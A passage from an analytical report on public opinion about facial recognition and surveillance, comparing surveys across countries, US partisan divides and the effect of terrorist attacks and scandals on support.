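The survey only partly supports the familiarity explanation. People who often used facial recognition for private purposes were more accepting of it in China and the United States, but people who had encountered it in many different places were more accepting only in Germany. Acceptance could also lead to familiarity, because people who dislike the technology may avoid using it.

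*Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), a later paper on the same four countries, added interviews and focused on government use of facial recognition in public. People were more willing to accept it if they trusted government institutions, thought central government should manage it and liked technology. Privacy concerns had the largest influence in all four countries. Awareness of a country's past surveillance also affected people's views.

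Strong opposition to facial recognition was lower in eastern Germany, at 9%, than in the west, at 15%, even though East Germany's secret police watched the population for decades. Kostka suggests that many eastern Germans hope for more order and stability. But the survey had only 172 eastern respondents, so the 6-point difference is barely larger than its margin of error, and the history of surveillance may have had no effect in either direction.

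### Would Chinese respondents say no?

Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their opposition for fear of the authorities. The researchers told participants that the data were anonymous but accept that cautious people may have given false answers anyway. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, therefore counted neutral answers as doubt, reasoning that "neither" is the safe reply for a Chinese citizen with misgivings. By that measure, 34% of respondents in China were doubters, compared with 53% in Britain, 56% in the United States and 63% in Germany. The adjustment leaves the countries in the same order, but it doesn't correct for people who falsely said they accepted the technology.

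List experiments found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese Communist Party by at least 20 points, which gives a rough idea of how much Chinese respondents might overstate their acceptance of facial recognition. Subtracting 20 points from that acceptance leaves 47%, about the same as in Britain and the United States and still above Germany. Subtracting 40 points would put China last. Both corrections are probably too large, because facial recognition is a less sensitive topic than support for the party.

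Chinese respondents' acceptance of government use of facial recognition was 16 points lower than their general acceptance of it, which is odd if they answered out of fear of the government. But 9% opposed facial recognition and only about 2% opposed the social credit system, a set of government schemes that reward and punish behaviour. Fear would produce that gap, although people may simply like social credit more.

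Chinese opinion looks much less enthusiastic on questions about companies and personal data, which are safer to answer honestly. In 2019 a research centre at the newspaper group Nandu surveyed just over 6,100 Chinese citizens. According to Kostka and colleagues, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of a traditional form of identification. In a Beijing News survey, more than 80% opposed facial recognition in the city's commercial zones and 96% worried about the security of their personal information. These results don't contradict the 67%, because people can accept a technology in general and still want another way into their own building, but they do make it a poor summary of Chinese opinion.

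### Australia, Britain and the United States

Kay Ritchie and colleagues began *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* with two focus groups each in Britain, Australia and China, held between May and July 2019 with 58 people in all. Participants in every country accepted searches for people who had committed crimes but disagreed about searches for anyone else. They trusted their own government with the technology more than they trusted foreign ones. Australians worried about its use in China, and a Chinese participant worried that it would deepen racial bias in American courts.

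Only the British and Australian groups brought up racial bias and bad press. Some of their participants weren't sure the technology was real, having seen it only in films and on television. At least one person in every group confused one-to-many searches with one-to-one checks, although the moderators had explained the difference.

The team then surveyed 3,124 people in Australia, Britain and the United States in December 2019 and January 2020. Most answers were on a six-point scale with no middle option, and the researchers counted the top three points as agreement.

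| | Australia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust police to use facial recognition responsibly | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Trust the government to | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| Trust private companies to | 12% | 13% | 27% |
| Comfortable with police searching for people on a watchlist | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comfortable with police searching for people not on one | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agree with police using it to track citizens | 20% | 24% | 32% |

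People in all three countries trusted the police most and companies least. Americans were less worried about companies and tracking than people in the other two countries, but they also trusted the police less.

Careless answers could explain some of that. All the American respondents came from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, while the British and Australian samples also drew on other sources. The researchers also collected Indian answers through MTurk, but dropped them because people contradicted themselves on related questions. On a six-point scale, someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of choosing an answer in the top half, so careless answers pull every result towards 50%.

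Careless answers may explain some of the differences between the American results and the British and Australian ones. If a quarter of the American respondents had clicked at random and the rest had answered like the British and Australians, 71% would have been comfortable with watchlist searches and 27% with searches for people not on a watchlist, exactly matching the table. A quarter is probably too high, because the researchers screened for careless answers. The same calculation gives 22% trust in companies, but the actual figure was 27%, so that difference is more likely to be real. Kostka and colleagues, who recruited respondents in another way, also found Americans the most accepting of companies.

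*The landscape of facial processing applications* describes another Australian survey, of 2,291 people, that found a similar mixture of privacy concerns and support for more effective policing. Ritchie and colleagues mention an Australian survey, possibly the same one, in which half of respondents thought facial recognition in public spaces intruded on their privacy.

### Britain, with more cameras every year

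Police use of facial recognition has grown more visibly in Britain than in any other country with regular polling. Thirteen forces in England and Wales now use or are trialling live facial recognition, according to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, a south London borough, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture. More than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force will put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

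Newswav's *Facial recognition cameras heading to London's West End* quotes Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, as saying that around 80% of Londoners support facial recognition. That is close to the average of MOPAC's last two annual results, but MOPAC asks about identifying violent criminals, a particularly popular purpose, and support was lower in the later result. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) claims an 8% rise in scepticism over a year, which would also suggest that support is falling, but the group doesn't name the survey.

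Opinium asked Londoners a broader set of questions in 2026, and *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported the results. In total, 70% supported at least some police use of facial recognition, but more than half said the police should use it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. If that means more than half of all Londoners, fewer than one in five backed police use without those conditions. The poll also found that 72% wanted the public to have a say, about two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and half saw a risk of racial bias. The national results were similar, with 69% wanting a say and 61% worried about errors.

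Face Int, which paid for the London poll, sells what it calls "privacy-first" face verification, so it may benefit from unease about police cameras. Respondents probably also picked their worries from a list, which raises the figures. But MOPAC's question didn't let people attach conditions to their answers, and Londoners' views probably lie somewhere between the two results.

On the basic question, independent surveys by King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner all got results similar to the Home Office's, according to POST. The surveys differ in what else they asked. In their June 2025 survey, King's and Liberty found significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation there is. They also asked who belongs on a watchlist, how the police should report errors, and what might change the minds of supporters and opponents. The Home Office's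 headline findings cover none of the legal questions, so they can't show how much support depends on a belief that strict rules already exist.

A year later Liberty commissioned another poll. In *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026), more than four in ten said the police should use facial recognition only once there are laws to regulate it. Liberty concluded that the public wants the rollout halted until there are safeguards. That overstates the result, since "more than four in ten" is presumably less than half.

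Polling companies, like campaigners, sometimes ask questions that lean one way. In February 2026, Ipsos asked people to choose between losing some privacy in public, if it helped the police catch more criminals, and protecting privacy, even if it made criminals harder to catch. 53% chose catching criminals and 24% chose privacy. Respondents had to assume that the cameras work, although 17% doubted that facial recognition would reduce crime. Trials don't always support that assumption. By August 2026, British Transport Police had tested live cameras at London stations for six months without a single confirmed match, with the threshold for a match set deliberately high.

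### The effect of calling it AI

The least favourable British results come from questions that mention artificial intelligence. In an October 2019 poll commissioned by the RSA, a British social policy charity, almost two in three Britons disagreed with the police using "artificial intelligence such as facial recognition technology" to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). Only three months earlier, 70% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents said they would permit facial recognition in criminal investigations.

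A gap that large can't come from people changing their minds, and the most obvious difference between the questions is the mention of AI. London polling in June 2026 supports this reading. In a Public First survey of more than 1,000 people for Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026), 40% opposed the police using AI "generally" and 33% supported it. But at least 60% supported almost all the particular uses the survey described, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders.

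The same survey found much less trust in the police than MOPAC did. Half of White Londoners and 46% of ethnic minority Londoners trusted the Metropolitan Police, compared with 70% of all Londoners in MOPAC's survey. Some people may be more polite about the police when MOPAC interviews them face to face, and question wording probably matters too. Trust varied more by party than by ethnicity. It was 62% among Labour voters and 60% among Conservatives, but 41% among supporters of the right-wing Reform UK and 31% among Greens.

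### Does any ranking of countries survive?

Morning Consult asked American voters a similar general question two months before the four-country survey, so its poll provides a check on that survey's American results. Morning Consult found 42% in support and 38% opposed, while Kostka and colleagues found 48% of Americans accepting and 25% opposed. Some of the gap may arise because "accept" is softer than "support" and because one poll left out people who had never heard of the technology. That still leaves an error of perhaps 5 to 10 points that the margins of error don't account for.

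Errors like these would cancel out if app users differed from everyone else by the same amount in each country, but there is no reason to expect that. It seems safest to ignore any gap under about 10 points, so Britain and the United States can't be ranked on general acceptance. Germany is 12 points below Britain. China is above Germany, unless its respondents were hiding a great deal of opposition, and probably above Britain and the United States. These rankings apply only to the general question. Americans are near the bottom on acceptance of government use and at the top on acceptance of use by companies.

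The ranking of users by public acceptance is much more consistent. Private companies came last in all four countries in one study and all three in the other, although the teams recruited differently and used different scales. The gap between central government and companies varied by country. Acceptance of use by central government was 43 points higher than acceptance of use by companies in China, 27 points higher in Britain, 22 in Germany and only 5 in the United States. The American gap is small enough to be an error, but Ritchie and colleagues found 16 points more trust in the government than in companies there, so the order is probably right.

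Support for facial recognition varies more by use than by country. Across Australia, Britain and the United States, 89% agreed with the police using it to search for people who had committed a crime and 25% agreed with the police using it to track citizens, a gap of 64 points. The largest reported gap between countries for any single use was 18 points, with 28% of Americans and 10% of Australians accepting companies using it to track citizens.

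The evidence on Chinese opinion of particular uses is thin because it comes from 20 people in two focus groups. When respondents to the four-country survey were asked where facial recognition is useful, they rated border checks, financial identity checks and phones highest, but the list was mostly of places and had no option for police searches.

Nobody has yet shown that the order holds in poorer democracies. eMarketer's *Attitudes Toward Facial Recognition Technology Among Adults in Select Countries* (2020) describes an online poll of 10,063 adults in ten countries, including India, from late 2019, but an online sample in India at that time missed most of the rural population. The poll also covered France, Italy and the Netherlands, whereas Germany is the only EU member in the two academic studies. None of the three studies included a Latin American country.

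## Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about it?

Democrats and Republicans disagree only slightly about whether the police should use facial recognition, but much more about who should regulate it and probably about whether immigration agents should have it. The fullest evidence is a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022).

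### Age, race and party in 2021

Pew asked whether widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good or bad idea for society. Overall, 46% said good, 27% said bad and 27% weren't sure.

| Group | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 48% | 25% | 26% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| Aged 18–29 | 35% | 42% | 22% |
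| Aged 30–49 | 43% | 30% | 26% |
| Aged 50–64 | 50% | 21% | 28% |
| Aged 65 and over | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| White | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Black | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Had heard a lot about police use | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Had heard nothing about it | 41% | 16% | 42% |

When the sample is split at age 50, 40% of younger adults and 52% of older ones said "good idea". That 12-point gap is more than twice the 5-point gap between the parties. The youngest and oldest groups are 19 points apart, but comparing that with the party gap is less fair, because it uses only the ends of the age range, while the parties are two large halves of the public. People whose education ended with high school were also 12 points more favourable than college graduates.

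The party gap is probably real, since its sampling error is only about 2 points before weighting. Age may explain a little of it. If the share of under-50s were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, age alone would produce a gap of about 1 point.

Age may no longer divide opinion more than party does. In August 2025, Morning Consult found that young voters' views had moved closer to older voters' views, while the party gap had grown from 6 to 12 points since 2019, though the increase could be sampling error.

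Black and white Americans disagreed far more about how police would use facial recognition than about whether that use was a good idea. In Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* (2022), 48% of Black adults thought police would definitely use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others, compared with 18% of white adults. The two groups were only 7 points apart on whether police use was a good idea. Many Black respondents evidently expected unfair treatment but still saw some value in the technology, or weren't ready to call it a bad idea.

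Among the public as a whole, about three-quarters thought police would find more missing people and solve crimes faster, but only a third thought crime would fall. About two-thirds thought police would be able to track everyone's location at all times. Most accepted police scanning people at concerts (63%) and protests (61%), but only 31% accepted scanning people as they walked down the street. 70% said a match should not be enough for an arrest if there was a small chance the software was wrong.

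People who had heard a lot about police use of facial recognition were as likely as those who had heard a little to call it a good idea (47%), but more likely to call it a bad idea (40% versus 27%). People who already distrust the police may follow such news more closely, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that learning about the technology turns undecided people against it.

### A wider gap over the rules

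Pew also asked who should set standards for police use, and here the parties were much further apart.

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use would be a good idea | 48% | 43% | +5 |
| Federal agencies should play a major role in setting standards | 35% | 61% | −26 |
| Police departments should play a major role | 56% | 45% | +11 |
| More worried that government will go too far in regulating | 59% | 36% | +23 |
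| More worried that it will not go far enough | 40% | 62% | −22 |

The partisan gap over federal standards is about five times the gap over the technology itself. Republicans and Democrats who agreed about facial recognition could therefore still disagree about regulating it, probably because the question about standards is also about the federal government. The president at the time, Joe Biden, was a Democrat, which may have made Republicans warier of federal rules.

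Some safeguards appealed to people of all views. Training officers in how the software makes mistakes would make police use more acceptable to 64% of respondents, and telling people which events and places the police scan would make it more acceptable to 53%. Letting people without criminal records opt out of the databases would make police use more acceptable to 45% but less acceptable to 26%, perhaps because some respondents thought opt-outs would stop the software from working.

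### Cues from politicians

Most people have little time to study a policy, so they often adopt the opinion of a politician or broadcaster they trust. Political scientists call signals from such figures elite cues. If Republican leaders praise facial recognition and Democratic leaders attack it, their voters' views should diverge even if nobody learns anything new about the technology.

Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that party cues have the most influence when a policy is unfamiliar or doesn't obviously belong to the left or right. When voters know or can guess a policy's consequences, those consequences influence them at least as much as the party behind it does. Police use of facial recognition is fairly easy to picture, and eight in ten of Pew's respondents had heard at least a little about it, so party cues should affect opinion on it less than opinion on a technical question about how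 agencies store the data.

There weren't many cues to follow in November 2021 either. By June 2022, the Biden administration had only begun to work out a position on police use of facial recognition, according to *Are Democrats and Republicans That Far Apart on Facial Recognition*, a column in the trade publication ID Tech Wire.

People may also take cues from the media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a 2020 American survey by Brewer and colleagues in which people who watched Fox News, a conservative channel, were more likely to support using facial recognition to monitor protests. Consuming news in general made little difference. But Fox may not have caused this support, since people who dislike protesters may be more likely to watch it.

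### Which party holds the White House

People may also tolerate surveillance more when their own party controls it. The best-known evidence comes from polls on phone surveillance under George W. Bush, a Republican, and Barack Obama, a Democrat, reported in Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) and Gallup (2013).

| Question | Under Bush: Republicans | Under Bush: Democrats | Under Obama: Republicans | Under Obama: Democrats |
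|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency phone surveillance is acceptable (January 2006 and June 2013) | 75% | 37% | 52% | 64% |
| Approve of a government database of phone records (2006 and 2013) | 49% | 16% | 32% | 49% |
| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email to prevent attacks (2002 and 2013) | 53% | 41% | 45% | 53% |

In the first row, Republicans went from being 38 points more likely than Democrats to accept the surveillance to being 12 points less likely. But a slim majority of Republicans still accepted it in 2013, so the parties didn't quite swap positions.

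The two questions in that row also differed. In 2006, interviewers asked about listening to terrorism suspects' calls and reading their emails without court approval. In 2013, they asked about secret court orders to track the call records of millions of people. The mention of courts can't explain the reversal, because Pew's experiment in July 2013 found that adding court approval raised support by similar amounts in both parties. But a Republican could consistently approve of listening to suspects and object to tracking millions of people.

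The other two rows help to rule that out. Gallup asked about a mass database of phone records both times, and the parties still reversed positions. In its 2006 figures, though, only 12% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats disapproved, which leaves more than a third of each party unaccounted for. The figures probably count only some of the answers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. A second Gallup article (2013) attributes the reversal to which party's president was running the programme.

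The email question is the best test because Pew repeated it. Overall support was 45% in both years, but the gap between the parties shifted by 20 points. Support was 12 points higher among Republicans the first time and 8 points higher among Democrats in 2013. The 2013 groups were small (165 Republicans and 238 Democrats), so the margin of error on that year's gap alone is about 12 points.

These reversals don't mean that most partisans dropped their principles. A change of this size needs only about one in ten people in each party to switch, according to *Virtually Unyielding Preference for Partisanship Over Principle* (2013), a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Some people also changed party between 2002 and 2013, which would move the figures without anyone changing their mind about email.

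Cues from party leaders help explain why the gap was smaller in 2013 than in 2006. Good Authority's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013), a post on a political science blog, noted that leaders of both parties supported the programme and that voters' views reflected this. Pew Research Center (2013) found much the same gap a week later, with 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approving.

The pattern also appeared when Dooley, Goetzen and Redmiles surveyed Americans in the summers of 2020 and 2021, before and after Biden replaced Trump as president. According to ID Tech Wire's column, Republicans were 9% more likely than Democrats to accept surveillance aimed at preventing terrorism in 2020, and Democrats were 9% more likely in 2021.

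The column suggested that the same might happen with police use of facial recognition. If a Republican president raised Republican support by 9 points and lowered Democratic support by 9, Pew's 5-point gap would grow to 23 points. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so a rough check is possible.

| Survey | President | Question | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2019 | Trump | Trust police to use it responsibly | 14 points |
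| Morning Consult, June 2019 | Trump | Support it in general | 6 points |
| Pew, November 2021 | Biden | Police use a good idea | 5 points |
| Morning Consult, August 2025 | Trump | Support it in general | 12 points |

(The first figure is from VentureBeat's *Pew*, a news article, which gives 65% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats.)

The gap under Trump in 2025 was about half what the column's reasoning implies, although the question was about general support, not police use. More importantly, Republicans were still the more supportive party under Biden, whereas the parties switched positions on phone surveillance when the presidency changed hands. The most likely reason is that the president runs the National Security Agency but not local police departments. A change of president should therefore affect opinion on federal uses of facial recognition more than opinion on police uses.

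Something similar may be happening with AI in general. *Support for AI Development* (2024) measured American opinion daily and found that average Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before, but Trump hadn't yet taken office, so voters can't have been reacting to anything his new administration had done. Support was falling overall, so Democratic support may have fallen more than Republican support rose.

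### Which agency the question names

Americans' views of law enforcement agencies differ widely by party. PRRI (2026) asked 5,479 adults in February 2026 for their opinion of two kinds of officer.

| Favourable view of | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local police officers | 67% | 86% | 68% | 57% | 29 points |
| ICE officers | 33% | 73% | 26% | 6% | 67 points |

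Democrats dislike ICE but not law enforcement as a whole. PRRI found that between September 2025 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with a favourable view of local police rose from 51% to 57%, while the share with a favourable view of ICE fell from 10% to 6%. Republican opinion of ICE has slipped too. *Americans’ Views of ICE Grow More Negative* (Cerda, 2026) reports a Pew survey from autumn 2025 in which two-thirds of Republicans viewed the agency favourably, down from 72% a year earlier. In the same survey, 84% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Pew's party groups include people who only lean towards a party, so its figures aren't directly comparable with PRRI's.

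The party gap in a poll on facial recognition could depend on which agency uses it. In the British Home Office's survey, people who trusted the police were 31 points more likely to support police use than people who didn't. If favourability has the same effect on support in America, the 29-point party gap in views of local police would produce a gap of about 9 points on facial recognition, which is within the range pollsters have found. The 67-point gap in views of ICE would produce a gap of about 21 points. This is only a rough guess at what a poll on ICE's face-scanning app would find, because it treats British trust as equivalent to American favourability. The gap may be larger, since immigration itself divides the parties. YouGov's June 2026 poll, in which more people opposed giving customer data to ICE than to the FBI, also suggests that the agency's name matters.

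Some uses are unpopular in both parties. In PRRI's survey, 93% of Democrats opposed a government database of Americans who protest against government actions, as did 65% of Republicans, even though a Republican was president. The 61% who accepted police scanning at protests in 2021 may have been thinking of safety at the event rather than a permanent record of who attended.

### Airports and the limits of left and right

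In Congress, some of the strongest opposition to facial recognition comes from an alliance of Democrats and privacy-minded Republicans. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, uses face scans to check travellers' identities, a form of one-to-one matching. LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists three Democratic and three Republican senators as sponsors of a bill to limit these scans.

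The bill would make a check by a human officer the default, limit scans to passengers who opted in, and require the TSA to delete the scans straight after the check. An earlier version, described in Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *In Midst of Busy Travel Season, Merkley, Kennedy, Colleagues Sound Alarm*, would have banned the scans altogether. The conservative Republicans John Kennedy and Roger Marshall joined the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in proposing that version.

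The 2025 bill stalled when Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, took it off the agenda. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* (2025) reports that airlines and travel groups lobbied against it, and that Republican lawmakers and aides accused the TSA of doing the same behind the scenes. Kennedy answered "hell yes" when asked whether the agency had done so. The dispute divided Republicans in Congress from a Republican administration, which the White House explanation alone wouldn't predict.

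Conservative voters were also getting mixed cues. *The same people who took your shoes now want your face*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, attacked the TSA for resisting the bill.

The alliance seems to depend on whose faces the government scans. Kennedy complained that the TSA was scanning "countless law-abiding Americans", and airport scans affect Republican voters as much as anyone else. A broader bill gets less Republican support. In September 2026, Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats, but no Republicans, reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition at all, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

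Voters don't seem to share the senators' concern, since a majority approved of facial recognition for airport security in Morning Consult's August 2025 poll. But both parties have long had a faction worried about privacy. In July 2013, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 43% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats were more concerned that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties than that they hadn't gone far enough to protect the country. Both parties also split that month in a House vote on curbing the National Security Agency.

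### Parties in Britain

The nearest British figures measure trust in the police. In the Police Foundation's London survey, Labour and Conservative voters trusted the Metropolitan Police about equally, but trust was about 20 points lower among supporters of Reform UK and 30 points lower among Greens. Applying the Home Office's 31 points again, Greens would be about 10 points less likely than Labour voters to support police use of facial recognition, and Reform supporters 6 or 7 points less likely. The guess is weakest for Reform supporters, who may want tougher policing even from a force they distrust.

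If that is right, the main division in Britain would be between the two traditional governing parties and the parties challenging them from the left and right. British politicians may also have less to gain than American ones from making surveillance a party issue. *Facial Recognition* (2020), which reports a survey in four countries, found that 44% of Britons supported government surveillance and 24% opposed it, compared with 31% and 37% of Americans.

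## Do incidents change opinion, and for how long?

Some incidents make surveillance look useful, such as a terrorist attack or a street camera helping police identify a bomber, while others make it look dangerous, such as a leak, a wrongful arrest or an officer using police cameras to stalk an ex-partner. *Ctrl-Shift* (2021), a study of American attitudes to privacy, reports an argument by Alan Westin, who helped write the Harris questions on terrorism. He held that Americans' willingness to let the government use their data had risen after incidents such as the September 2001 attacks and fallen after ones such as the Watergate scandal. The polls support Westin on attacks, which raise support for surveillance for at least several months. There is much less evidence on misuse, and very little of it concerns facial recognition.

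### Street cameras after the London bombings

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and a bus. Camera footage helped police identify the bombers. Harris had asked Americans about seven police powers a month earlier. It asked about all seven again in February 2006 and about four of them in July 2006, so the figures Corning and Singer collected allow a comparison of opinion before and after the attack.

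| Share of Americans in favour | Sept 2001 | June 2005 | Feb 2006 | July 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cameras in streets and public places | 63% | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| More monitoring of mobile phones and email | 54% | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Monitoring of internet chat rooms | 63% | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| Closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions | 81% | 62% | 66% | 61% |
| Average of all seven powers | 74% | 62% | 67% | – |

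Support for street cameras had stayed between 58% and 61% since March 2002. It then rose 11 points in 13 months, more than twice the margin of error on the difference, to 7 points above its level just after the September 2001 attacks.

Corning and Singer suggest that the footage of the bombers was the reason. The other rows make this less certain, because support for monitoring phones and email rose by 15 points over the same period, and the footage gave people no reason to favor that. All seven powers gained support between June 2005 and February 2006. Cameras gained 8 points and the other six gained about 4 on average, so the footage may explain around half of the early rise in support for cameras. The rest could be a general reaction to the bombings or to something else that happened in those months. In December 2005, for example, the press revealed that the National Security Agency had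 been listening to some Americans' calls without court approval, and most Republicans defended it.

CBS News also polled on street cameras in July 2005, when 71% called them a good idea and 23% a bad one. In 1998, 34% had called them a bad idea. But the 2005 question mentioned reducing "the threat of terrorism", while the 1998 question mentioned reducing crime. Pew's 2013 experiment found that describing phone surveillance as part of anti-terrorism efforts raised support by 9 points, so the new wording could account for most of the change.

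Americans grew more concerned about privacy over this period. The share who thought the right to privacy was basically safe fell from 34% in July 2002 to 16% in September 2005, two months after the London bombings.

### How quickly support fell after September 2001

Harris first asked about these powers after the September 2001 attacks, so its polls show how fast support fell but not how much the attacks had raised it. Average support for the same seven powers was 74% in September 2001, 66% in March 2002, 65% in February 2003 and 62% in February 2004. More than half of the 12-point fall came in the first six months. (Support for scanning faces fell by 9 points in the first 17 months, the same as the average.)

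The average then stayed between 62% and 64% until the London bombings. If 62% was also the normal level before September 2001, about 60% of the attacks' effect had faded after six months and nearly three-quarters after 17 months. The normal level may have been lower, in which case some of the effect remained in 2005.

The increase after the London bombings lasted longer. A year later, support for surveillance cameras and for monitoring phones and chat rooms was still rising. No later Harris figures show when the increase ended.

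### Surveys interrupted by an attack

Sometimes an attack happens partway through a survey. People who answered just before and just after the attack should otherwise be similar, so a difference between their answers is probably due to the attack. Researchers call this a natural experiment because people fall into the two groups by chance.

The 2005 London bombings happened during that year's British Social Attitudes Survey, which interviewed people from May to November. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) compared support, before and after the attack, for measures such as tapping phones, banning demonstrations and detaining suspects without trial. People interviewed in the first week after the bombings were more afraid of terrorism than those interviewed before, but no more supportive of these measures. Support then rose within a month by about 40% of a standard deviation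 (a measure of how widely answers are spread) and stayed at that level until the survey ended, about four months after the attack.

The delay suggests that people did not simply panic. Newspapers spent the first week describing the attack and discussed new security measures more in the following weeks, when opinion changed. A widely reported speech by Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister, had no visible effect. Only people who had voted Conservative that May became more willing to restrict freedoms, and university graduates did not change their views.

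Other events could have contributed to the later rise. Two weeks after the bombings, four more men tried and failed to set off bombs in London. The next day the police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for one of them. The estimates for August to November therefore measure the combined effect of that summer's events.

*Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022) had far more respondents. Its data came from a website that matches British voters with parties. Thousands of people were visiting the site each day when terrorists attacked London Bridge shortly before the 2017 and 2019 general elections. The researchers compared people who used the site up to three days before each attack with people who used it up to three days after. They matched the two groups exactly on age, sex, education, region, political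 interest, political orientation and past vote, which left about 1,100 to 12,500 people in each comparison.

Support for tough security policies rose by 3.5 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 after the 2017 attack, and by about 3 points after the 2019 one. The policies included internet monitoring and police stop-and-search powers. Neither political leaning nor distance from London made a difference. The site's users were younger and better educated than the public, so the figures may not apply exactly to everyone.

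These points are averages on a scale, so they can't be compared directly with a change in the share of people in favour. A rough conversion is possible if opinions follow a bell curve and half the public was in favour before the attack.

| Attack | Effect in standard deviations | Rough equivalent in a poll |
|---|---|---|
| London Bridge, 2017 and 2019 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 50% rises to 54–57% |
| September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004 | About twice as large | 50% rises to 59–63% |
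| London bombings, 2005 (Epifanio and colleagues) | About 0.4 | 50% rises to 66% |

The last figure is probably too high as a general guide. Germann and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of the 2005 bombings and found effects about the same size as those of the London Bridge attacks. The studies covered various attitudes and periods, which may explain part of the difference.

The two studies also differ on timing, since opinion changed within three days in 2017 but not within a week in 2005. One possible reason is that British parties were campaigning in 2017 and voters already knew the arguments about security. Another is that an ordinary survey interviews too few people in one week to detect a small effect, although the 2005 survey was large enough to detect the increase in fear.

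Several studies of attacks since 2015 found no effect, which some researchers take as a sign that people have become used to terrorism. The London Bridge results count against this. Attacks also still make people slightly more likely to see terrorism as important. *Do Terrorists Get the Attention They Want?* combined five incidents in Europe and found that people interviewed three to five days afterwards were 2 or 3 percentage points more likely to name it as an important issue.

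### The Boston Marathon bombing

Apart from Harris's in 2001, the only polling figure on facial recognition from straight after an attack on American soil comes from TIME and CNN. Their poll after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 found 79% support, almost the same as in 2004. It also found 81% support for more street cameras, up 11 points since July 2006. Opposition to monitoring phones and email was 59%, up 13 points since 2006, according to Biometric Update's *Americans mostly in favor of facial recognition at public events*.

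This pattern fits the idea that people favor a tool that worked. Camera footage helped identify the two bombers, and facial recognition software did not. But the comparison spans seven years for cameras and nine for facial recognition, and much else changed in that time, including how many people carried smartphones with cameras.

*U.S. Attitudes toward Terrorism and Counterterrorism* compares separate samples of Americans surveyed just before and just after the bombing. In both, about one in six people said they had thought in the past week about the possibility of an attack in the United States. If even a bombing shown on live television did not raise that share, one poll taken days later is a poor guide to whether opinion on facial recognition had changed.

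### Clearview AI, George Floyd and the wrongful arrests

Three events in the first half of 2020 could have turned Americans against police use of facial recognition. In January, the *New York Times* reported that the company Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media so that police could search them. In May, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man. During the protests that followed, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM said they would stop selling facial recognition to police, at least for a time. In June, the press reported that Detroit police had arrested another Black man, Robert Williams, for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's camera footage.

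Pollsters asked none of the repeated questions on facial recognition in 2020, so the polls can't directly show how that year's events affected opinion. Morning Consult found 42% general support in June 2019 and 48% in August 2025. If the events reduced support, it had recovered within about five years.

Floyd's killing should have affected Black Americans' view of the police more than white Americans', so comparing the two groups offers a rough check on its effect. In Pew's June 2019 survey, Black adults were 7 points more likely than white adults to distrust the police with facial recognition. In November 2021, they were 7 points less likely to call police use of it a good idea. There is no sign that the gap widened, but this is weak evidence because Pew asked different questions in the two surveys.

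The steepest known fall in support among Black voters, 12 points in Morning Consult's polls, came between August 2018 and June 2019, before any of these events. Someone comparing only the 2018 poll with one from 2021 might well have attributed the drop to the events of 2020.

Even with a good series of polls, it would have been hard to separate the causes of a change in opinion that year, because the pandemic began in March and governments started to discuss tracking people's contacts and movements. *Ctrl-Shift* cites research that found low to modest American support for such measures. A fall in support for facial recognition could have come from the pandemic, the killing, the arrests, or all three.

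### Licence-plate cameras in 2026

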